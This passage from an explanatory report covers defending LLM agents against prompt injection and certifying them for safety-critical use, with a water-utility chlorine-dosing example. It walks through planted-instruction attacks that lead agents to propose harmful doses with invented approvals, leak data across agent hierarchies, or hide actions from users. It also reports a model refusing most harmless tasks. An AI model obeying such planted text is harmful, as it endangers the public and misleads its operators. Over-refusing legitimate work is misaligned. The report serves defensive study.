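In a plain agent, the model may ignore the planted instruction. If the model follows it, the agent proposes a dose of 1.0 and reports the invented approval. The agent's account has permission to propose doses, so the server accepts the request, and the controller would accept the value. That dose would leave no chlorine in the water, according to the utility's formula. Only the operator can still prevent this, but the operator sees a permitted value with a convincing reason.

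In a CaMeL-style agent, the planner writes a program like this before anything opens the email:

```
email  = newest_email("maintenance")
report = reader("Faulty sensor? Hand-test result?", email)
if report.faulty_sensor == "none":
    level = sensor_reading()
else:
    level = report.hand_test
propose_dose(current_dose() + 0.8 - level)
```

Even if the reader is completely deceived, it can return only a sensor name and a number, so the email cannot add an action, change the formula or place an invented approval on the operator's screen. The interpreter also records that the hand-test result came from outside and can show the operator that source next to the proposed dose.

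The attacker can still influence the sensor name and the number without prompt injection. Suppose a second email contains no instructions but states that a sensor is faulty and that a hand test found 1.3, when the true level is 0.8. The reader extracts both statements correctly. The program uses the hand test instead of the sensor reading and proposes a dose of 2.0 + 0.8 − 1.3 = 1.5, which is within the permitted range. If the operator approves, only about 0.3 will remain in the water. A second false report of 1.3 would lower the dose to 1.0.

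The label shows that the number came from an email, but not whether it is true. The utility could forbid any dose that depends on an email, which would stop the attack but leave no reason to read the mailbox. It would be better to accept a hand test only if it roughly agrees with another sensor, and otherwise have the operator take a sample. The controller could also limit how much the dose can change in a day, so that a series of small false reports could not quickly add up to a large change. Process engineers used such checks long before LLMs existed, and the checks would also catch an honest contractor's typing error.

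### Successors to CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still provides protection when every agent in a group runs it. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications. That agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

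The planted text did not change the plans of the coordinating agent or the database agent. But the coordinating agent included the summary in the sentence it sent to the notification agent, whose planner treats such sentences as the user's request. That planner followed the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent followed its own plan, but the notification agent's plan was based partly on untrusted text.

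Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond one example. If agents can pass on what their tools return, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool allows some request that exposes a planner to untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries labelled data, which the receiving planner cannot see. If the utility split its agent into one for mail and one for dosing, it would need similar channels between them.

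In Multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which of the planner's prewritten branches the program runs. At the utility, for example, the false report made the program use the hand test instead of the sensor.

CaMeLoT addresses rules that concern a whole plan. CaMeL checks each action when the program reaches it, so it cannot naturally express a requirement such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". It may also discover a missing approval only at the last step, after the owner has paid for all the earlier model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues turn the plan into a diagram of its possible states and check it before anything runs. The utility could require:

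*AG(propose_dose → second_sensor_read)*

*AG* means "in every state on every possible path". The rule rejects any plan that could propose a dose without first reading the second sensor. When a plan fails, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try to repair the plan. Because the checker simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also cannot determine in advance whether the two sensors will agree, so a policy still has to compare their readings while the program runs.

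### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark to groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each design. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

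| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks of this kind. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests mainly on how it is built, with the test as supporting evidence. The team also ran every test without security policies, which isolates the protection that comes from planning in advance. The results give little evidence about attacks that corrupt data inside a permitted action, like the false chlorine reading, or about how many legitimate actions a strict policy would block.

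CaMeL reduced usefulness more on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents, than in the earlier AgentDojo result. It lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Because the two benchmarks contain different tasks, an owner cannot assume that a small loss on one job will be small on another.

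Some of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent sees the output and adapts. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A plant with a dozen tools would only have to do this once. Two LLMs also cost more to run than one, but the reader's work is easier, and Willison points out that a small local model could do it. The utility's emails and sensor data would then never reach the company that supplies the planner.

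Better models seem to lose less usefulness under CaMeL, but they also resist more of the benchmark's attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's score that the extra design is unnecessary, because their attacks were fixed in advance and, in large tests, adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tried. A model's own caution can also make it less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test.

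Completing 13 fewer tasks in a hundred is acceptable for an agent that controls a chlorine pump if the operator uses the ordinary dosing rule whenever a task fails. It is much less acceptable for an agent that handles hospital admissions at night, where an unfinished task can itself cause harm.

### Policy checks in production

Companies can enforce checks outside the model without adopting CaMeL. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft engineers built for agents managing cloud networks across hundreds of data centres. The agents can read information about network devices and the core platform but cannot change either. They hand any repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested.

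Ordinary code checks each request at five levels, from general access to the platform down to individual values. A policy might let an agent look up a device but reject any update whose target name begins with "prod". It can also limit the agent to ten devices and end its access when the incident ends. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because the models had hallucinated abilities. A rule that denies everything not expressly allowed stops such attempts, whether they result from an error or an attack.

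The team reports no unauthorised changes in eight months, and says the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges while wrongly denying 0.3% of legitimate operations. Nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed these results. It is also unclear how much use they are based on, since the engineers mention thousands of operations a day in one place and 450 agent operations a day in another. "Unauthorised" is also a narrow term here, because a change would count as authorised if a planted message led an agent to request the wrong playbook and that playbook had permission to run.

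At a waterworks, the equivalent of a playbook would be a small set of tested dosing procedures. The agent could recommend one of them but never invent a dose.

### Who writes the policies?

The protection a policy check provides depends on how well the policy is written. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still struggles to set access rules for Amazon's cloud services, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to set such rules. Rules that are too strict would also cause the excessive approval requests that NIST warns about.

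Checking each action against a correct rule can still miss what the actions amount to together. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. To catch this, the policy's author would have to anticipate the need to distinguish paying an existing bill from making a commitment.

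At Microsoft, the team responsible for each tool writes the policy for it. After the company moved this work from a central group, the median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Malik and colleagues concede that this assumes each team knows enough about security. Many small utilities have no such team. CaMeLoT can use an LLM to turn written requirements into formal rules, which saves effort, but someone still has to check that each rule matches the original requirement.

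Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue more broadly that research of this kind, including the six design patterns, is either too specific to one application or too general for an organisation to put into practice. This fairly describes the gap between a research paper and a purchasing contract, but the gap matters less for an agent with one narrow job. The chlorine agent has only one action that can hurt anybody, and the engineers who would write its policy already know the safe limits.

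### Work that nobody can plan in advance

All these designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. A request such as "Read this email and do what it asks" does not, because the steps are in the untrusted text. In much investigative work, the steps also depend on what the agent finds. An agent cannot use the result of one database query to choose the next if it is not allowed to see the data, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found that some system-level designs still gave protection, but that vaguely specified tasks were especially vulnerable.

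For such work, an owner can let the agent explore freely but limit what it can complete. OpenAI suggests identifying the "maximum completed effect", the most serious result an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In its example, a coding agent fixing a fault finds instructions in the code to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Even if the agent is deceived, the repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can only propose a fix, not deploy it. It may still waste time or propose something harmful.

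This approach works for code because a draft can wait to be checked. It also works for a chlorine dose, within limits. It offers little in an emergency where an agent must read unfamiliar reports, decide what to do and act within seconds, because any independent check strong enough to stop a deceived agent would also remove the speed that was the reason for using the agent.

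## The case for safety certification by sector regulators

Those who favour certification by sector regulators want generative AI to meet the same standard as any other component on which lives depend. The fixed dose range that limits a deceived agent at the waterworks is an old kind of safeguard, and in several industries nobody may rely on such a safeguard until they have shown a regulator that it works. An airline cannot fly passengers in an aircraft type that lacks a certificate, and a manufacturer cannot sell a pacemaker in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

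The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) argues in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that the evidence should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it should have to qualify if people use the output in safety work without that check.

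The argument for having sector regulators certify safety is that they understand the consequences of a failure. A general AI agency might know how often a model misreads an instruction, but not how long a town can safely drink under-chlorinated water.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment and procedures working correctly. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, and some industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars.

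Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the events that could hurt people and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. At the water utility, one such event is a chlorine overdose. For each event they define a safety function, an action that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there. For the overdose, it might be to stop the dosing pump and close the valve to the town if the chlorine level after treatment stays above 4 milligrams per litre for 60 seconds. The valve has to close too, because stopping the pump alone would soon send undisinfected water to the taps.

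How reliable the safety function must be depends on how much risk it has to remove. Suppose the utility tolerates one dangerous overdose in 20,000 years, or 0.00005 a year. Its ordinary dosing controls would cause one every ten years, and an operator who hears the alarm fails to prevent one in ten of those. The automatic shutdown may then fail with a probability of at most

*0.00005 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.005*

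which is once in every 200 times the plant needs it. IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

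Low demand means the plant needs the function no more than once a year. The utility's shutdown falls in this column and has to reach SIL 2. At the strictest end of SIL 4, a function fails dangerously about once in 114,000 years, a rate that testing alone could not demonstrate in any practical time.

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in it. For each safety integrity level (SIL), IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, as well as a target failure rate. The methods become stricter at each higher level.

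The multiplication above is valid only if the controls, the alarm and the shutdown fail independently of one another. Generative AI can break this independence without affecting the shutdown. If one agent both proposes the dose and ranks the operator's alarms, a single hostile email could cause an overdose and hide the warning. The alarm would then provide no protection, and the utility should expect a dangerous overdose every 2,000 years instead of every 20,000. If the agent also caused a dangerous dose every year rather than every ten years, the interval would drop to 200 years.

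#### The safety case

The operator then has to convince the regulator with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. At the utility, the main claim might be that the agent cannot cause a dangerous overdose. That claim would depend on smaller ones: the shutdown works without the agent, the agent cannot change the shutdown's settings, and staff test the chlorine sensor every month. Wiring diagrams, access lists and test records would support these claims, and the regulator's job is to look for the weakest one.

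Dai and colleagues would give AI systems more autonomy only if similar links were in place. Each safety property needs a measurable signal, an action decided in advance for when the signal shows a problem, and a named person to handle it.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and challenge it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Owners of an AI agent that has run for a year without trouble could easily make the same assumption.

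### Why a language model fits badly

The specification of the chlorine shutdown fits in one sentence, and a reviewer can find the lines of code that carry it out. A machine learning model has neither a specification of this kind nor code that a reviewer can trace to one, for reasons ISO and IEC explain in their technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so there is no list of required behaviours to check the model against. The problem is worse for an LLM than for the small models ISO and IEC mostly had in mind, because its developer chose the training text for general ability rather than for any one plant.

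In ordinary safety software, engineers match each hazard with a measure against it and test that measure separately. They cannot do this inside a neural network. Extra training examples meant to reduce one risk may weaken the model's handling of another, and nobody can identify the parameters responsible. Testers can also check that they have run every branch of an ordinary program, but this check gives little information about a network. They cannot try every possible input either, so an LLM would remain unpredictable even without its built-in randomness.

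A certificate also applies to only one version of a product, but an owner who rents an LLM over the internet may find that the supplier has replaced it. Even a frozen model can perform worse when the conditions around it change, for example when the utility's contractors adopt a new reporting format.

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

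### A certified monitor around an uncertified model

The usual way around these difficulties is to restrict the model to proposing actions and to certify a separate, much simpler device that keeps the process within safe limits whatever the model proposes.

IEC 61508 already covers control systems that do not meet its requirements. The owner of such a system may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one dangerous failure every 11 years. The safety calculation therefore cannot assume a lower rate for an uncertified LLM, however well it performs in trials.

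TR 5469 describes two main arrangements. In one, a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a back-up, such as the utility's ordinary dosing rule or a complete stop. In the other, a supervisor restricts the model's output to a safe envelope, a set of actions that engineers have shown to be acceptable.

Fixed limits on the output are often not enough, because many processes respond slowly. A dose of 3.0 milligrams per litre may be harmless for ten minutes and harmful for a day. Chlorine already in the pipe also keeps moving after the pump stops. The monitor therefore has to track the water as well as the proposed dose, and act while the plant can still reach a safe state. Control engineers can calculate the states from which a back-up can always recover, though the calculations tend to leave out some states that are safe. If the resulting envelope is too narrow, the model can do only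 what the limiter would have done, and the owner gains nothing by using the model.

The agent also affects how good the monitor has to be. If the agent proposes dangerous doses more than once a year, the shutdown no longer counts as a low-demand function, and the utility has to use the last column of the SIL table. A SIL 2 function in that column fails dangerously once in roughly 114 to 1,140 years. Because dangerous proposals would be so frequent, almost every such failure would soon lead to an overdose.

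#### Where no safe limit exists

A monitor works if sensors can measure danger without the model's help, engineers can express the limit as a formula, and the plant has a safe state and enough time to reach it. Chlorine dosing, boiler pressure and train speed meet these conditions, but many of the tasks people want an LLM to do don't.

Suppose an LLM reads a patient's notes and attributes the chest pain to indigestion. A monitor could reject a prescription that exceeds the maximum dose or conflicts with a recorded allergy, but it would have to work out the right diagnosis to reject this one. Similarly, software can stop an ambulance dispatcher's AI from sending a vehicle that is already busy, but no simple rule can determine which of two callers is closer to death. Dispatch also has no safe state, because sending the ambulance to the wrong caller or to nobody can be fatal.

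One option in TR 5469 is to train a second neural network to estimate when the first is likely to be wrong. But neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, and the second network would need the same certification that the first could not get.

For such tasks, a regulator has to assess the model itself for a narrow use, or restrict the model to advice that a qualified person can check. Direct assessment has a precedent in medicine, where regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, based on trials that measure benefits and side effects in a defined group of patients. But a drug's composition stays the same after approval, while a model can be updated and attacked with deceptive inputs.

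### TR 5469 and its successor

ISO and IEC sort AI by its role in a safety system and by how well existing methods can assess it. They give six usage levels, shown here with examples from the utility:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to decide automatically | An LLM decides when to stop the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | An LLM diagnoses faults in the shutdown's sensors |
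| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An LLM writes the shutdown's code |
| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decisions | An LLM drafts the shutdown's test plan |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The agent's proposals change how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An assistant summarises office records on a separate network |

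Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet them, but engineers can make up the difference with additional methods. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for Class III at any usage level from A1 to C. They expected deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. A general-purpose LLM seems to belong in Class III for now, because nobody can list the properties it would need or show that it has them.

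A certified shutdown does not automatically make the chlorine agent acceptable. The agent sits at level C because the more bad proposals it makes, the more often the shutdown has to act. The utility could design the shutdown on the assumption that the agent always proposes a dangerous dose. The agent's behavior could then be no worse than the calculation allowed for, and an assessor might accept that it belonged at level D.

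Nobody can certify a product against TR 5469, because it contains information but no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, on example applications, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope of the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The utility would need those because its agent reads email from strangers.

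### Aviation

Europe has gone furthest in writing rules for AI in aircraft, though few of them are final. EASA sorts AI into four levels. At level 0, AI processes information in the background. It assists people at level 1, acts under their oversight at level 2, and works with little or no human intervention at level 3. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3, where the human user may be far away or absent, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

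*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that LLMs are now within scope. An applicant could use an off-the-shelf LLM after a careful performance evaluation, but only within strict limits on how critical the function is. Those limits might allow an assistant that finds a page in a manual, but would probably rule out one that flies the aircraft.

EASA would have applicants show that their training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the system stays within a precisely described set of operating conditions, rather than trace each behaviour to a requirement. Both are difficult to show for a commercial LLM, because its developer may not reveal the training data and "any text that a pilot might type" is not a precise set of conditions. According to the same post, EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance by one level if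 an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The exception is important because an applicant could otherwise use a favourable average to excuse weak evidence about rare failures.

EASA's proposed rules are narrower. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that generative AI will come later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

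Manufacturers also need an agreed engineering method. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have had a joint committee working on one since 2019. Its main product will be a guideline for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August 2025 slides give a target publication date of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while a EUROCAE listing gives 31 December 2026.

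In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 sets out principles but not approval criteria. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower. It also separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, which are much harder to assure. The agency is working with three vendors on AI to ease the workload of air traffic controllers. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that the project does not focus on "safety critical functions".

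Current models may not be ready even for some less critical jobs. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested LLMs with multiple-choice questions on aviation operations. The best model answered 82.7% correctly, up from roughly 75% for the best in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, though that figure comes from a small, informal quiz at a conference. The paper presents such tests as a precondition for uses that are not safety-critical. A regulator could use them to reject a poor model, but a pass would not show how the model behaves with a tired pilot or a misleading document.

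### Medical devices

The FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. According to Mondaq, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by November 2025, none of them for mental health conditions. It therefore has more experience approving AI than most regulators, though mainly with products that do one thing, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan.

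The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again a year later, when the topic was mental health devices. According to the FDA's summary of the second meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the chair said the panel would not focus on broadly available AI tools. Certification by sector regulators is limited in the same way, because a company that sells an LLM as a therapist needs authorisation, but a patient can confide in a general-purpose chatbot that no medical regulator has examined.

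On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA sees risks in these devices that other software does not have, including confabulation (hallucination). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA might grade a device's risk partly by its independence. The scale runs from information that does not direct an action, to information that does, to supervised autonomous action, to fully autonomous action. A chatbot that explains what a blood test measures would be at the bottom, and a device that adjusts insulin without human approval would be at the top.

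FDA (2026) also asks how to monitor devices after they reach patients and how to treat agents and foundation models, the general-purpose models that many products depend on. The comment period ended on 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive vision for regulating such technology. Makers of generative devices must still use the existing routes to market. These routes do not ban generative AI, but they do not specify what evidence would be enough for it.

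### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They sort uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and by the AI's autonomy. Their existing safety rules still apply. The paper sets no new requirements and covers AI in general, so it does not set out a specific way for a plant to get an LLM approved.

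The three countries have different regulatory traditions. A British operator can choose its technology but has to justify it in a safety case. American rules are more detailed. Under one of them, a nuclear plant may change equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis without prior NRC approval only if the change passes several tests. One test is that the change must cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. An engineer can usually judge this for a new valve, but nobody has a dependable figure for an LLM that advises the control room.

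The NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 describes four levels of use, from insight that cannot affect plant safety to full autonomy. The document assistants that US reactors have adopted belong at the lowest level. At the next level, AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and people carry them out. The move to that level is easy to miss because the same assistant could reach it if an operator asked which valve to close instead of where to find the procedure.

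### Would certification freeze the models?

AI developers release new models every few months, while approval of a safety component can take years. A certified LLM could soon be out of date and might stay in use with a known weakness to prompt injection because its owner is waiting for permission to replace the model.

The FDA has a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency express authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

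Such a plan works well for a model that reads heart scans. The maker can commit to retraining it on images from new scanners and to releasing the update only if it misses no more cases than before on a fixed test set. The plan works less well for a product built on another developer's LLM, because a new version may change thousands of behaviours that the device maker never listed. The maker could keep the old version, if the supplier still offers it, or repeat all the tests before each change. Neither option fully solves the problem, and the FDA's August questions on foundation models suggest that the agency has not settled it.

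Where a certified monitor is possible, it is a better way to keep certification from delaying updates. If a utility's safety case relies only on the monitor's shutdown function and assumes the agent could behave as badly as possible, the utility can replace the LLM every month without reopening the case. Certification slows down AI most in work such as diagnosis, where no monitor can catch the error and a faulty update could harm many patients before anyone noticed.

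### Do sector regulators know enough about AI?

An inspector who understands pumps may be unable to judge a claim about a neural network. Regulators acknowledge this problem. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask what expertise, documents and access they need, and whether they can review each piece of evidence themselves or need an independent assessor. It also advises them to bring together specialists in safety, data, cybersecurity and law, and to hold informal technical talks with applicants before they formally apply.

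A regulator that lacks expertise tends to rely on the company it oversees. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff. The aircraft had a new flight control function that could push the nose down repeatedly based on one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. The software was ordinary, and engineers could have traced every line. With an LLM, the company itself may be unable to explain the behaviour, so a regulator that depends on the company's account is in an even weaker position.

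A single AI regulator for every sector would still have a gap in expertise, because its staff would have to learn about flight controls and chlorine. Dividing the work is more promising. CAISSI or a similar institute could test how a model responds to hostile text, and the sector regulator could decide whether the results are good enough for a given use. However, CAISSI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a sector regulator could not count on getting the results.

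Sector regulators also have powers that a testing institute lacks. Dai and colleagues recount that in December 2025 a US regulator disclosed a recall of Waymo's self-driving cars over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. A regulator can see that such behaviour is unacceptable and require a correction without understanding the whole driving system. But the fault came to light on public roads, and if regulators learn about dangerous behaviour this way, the first failures may kill people.

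## Can models be trained to resist hostile instructions?

The need for much of the containment and exclusion described so far depends on how well models can resist injection. If the water utility could rely on its agent to ignore every instruction in a contractor's email, it could do without CaMeL, which leaves some tasks unfinished. Its auditors could accept free text as input, and people who want generative AI kept out of safety decisions would have to base their case on hallucination alone.

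Perfect resistance would still not make the agent safe, because a false chlorine reading contains no instruction to resist.

### Training, marking and filtering

One defence is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. The owner's standing instructions come first and the user's request second, while text that arrives through a tool, such as an email, has no authority. The developer plants instructions in training documents and rewards the model for completing the user's task without following them. OpenAI automates part of this with a model called GPT-Red. GPT-Red searches for prompt injections that work, and OpenAI trains its products to resist them.

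Developers also label untrusted text, as described earlier. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting.

Filters work outside the main model. Anthropic runs filters it calls probes in many of its products to inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it. Some products also have a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

### How the defences of 2025 failed

Researchers often tested such defences on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches with large computing budgets and a contest with more than 500 participants.

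Adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% with adapted attacks. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search found a working attack in 69%, and the human participants together found one in all of them.

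These results are more useful for deciding how to test a defence than for judging current models, which are newer than those tested. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so they did not try to measure the resources an attack would require. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Public contests gave lower success rates, partly because participants tried many attacks that failed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which the security company Gray Swan paid participants for making agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. About 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents produced more than 60,000 violations, a success rate of roughly 3%. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark based on this contest because its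 models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

Gray Swan ran a harder contest in late 2025 with the British and US government AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. The utility should worry most about this kind of attack, because the operator sees only the agent's proposal and the reason it gives.

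Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. However, they had unusual advantages, because they could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind.

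### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports how often attacks succeeded in three kinds of work:

| Work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios broken, with filters |
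|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

These figures are for the model with extended reasoning on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt worked. Opus 4.8, released about two months earlier, failed in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browser attempts without filters, so the improvement was large.

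The browser test was too limited to confirm the optimistic reading in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It allowed only ten attempts per scenario, and even if every attack fails in a sample of 129 scenarios, about 2% of similar ones could still be vulnerable. In the coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models, which is easier to resist than one that practises on the model itself. Results for one kind of work also may not apply to another. Without filters, Claude Mythos 5 failed to resist 0.45% of attack attempts in coding but 29.7% in the browser.

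OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, failed on 0.21%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and this test, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with one kind of attacker.

OpenAI also tested for the weakness its agents had shown in July, when they acted on messages from one another. It gave agents access to a simulated message board with posts urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. Astra did not follow them in any run, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

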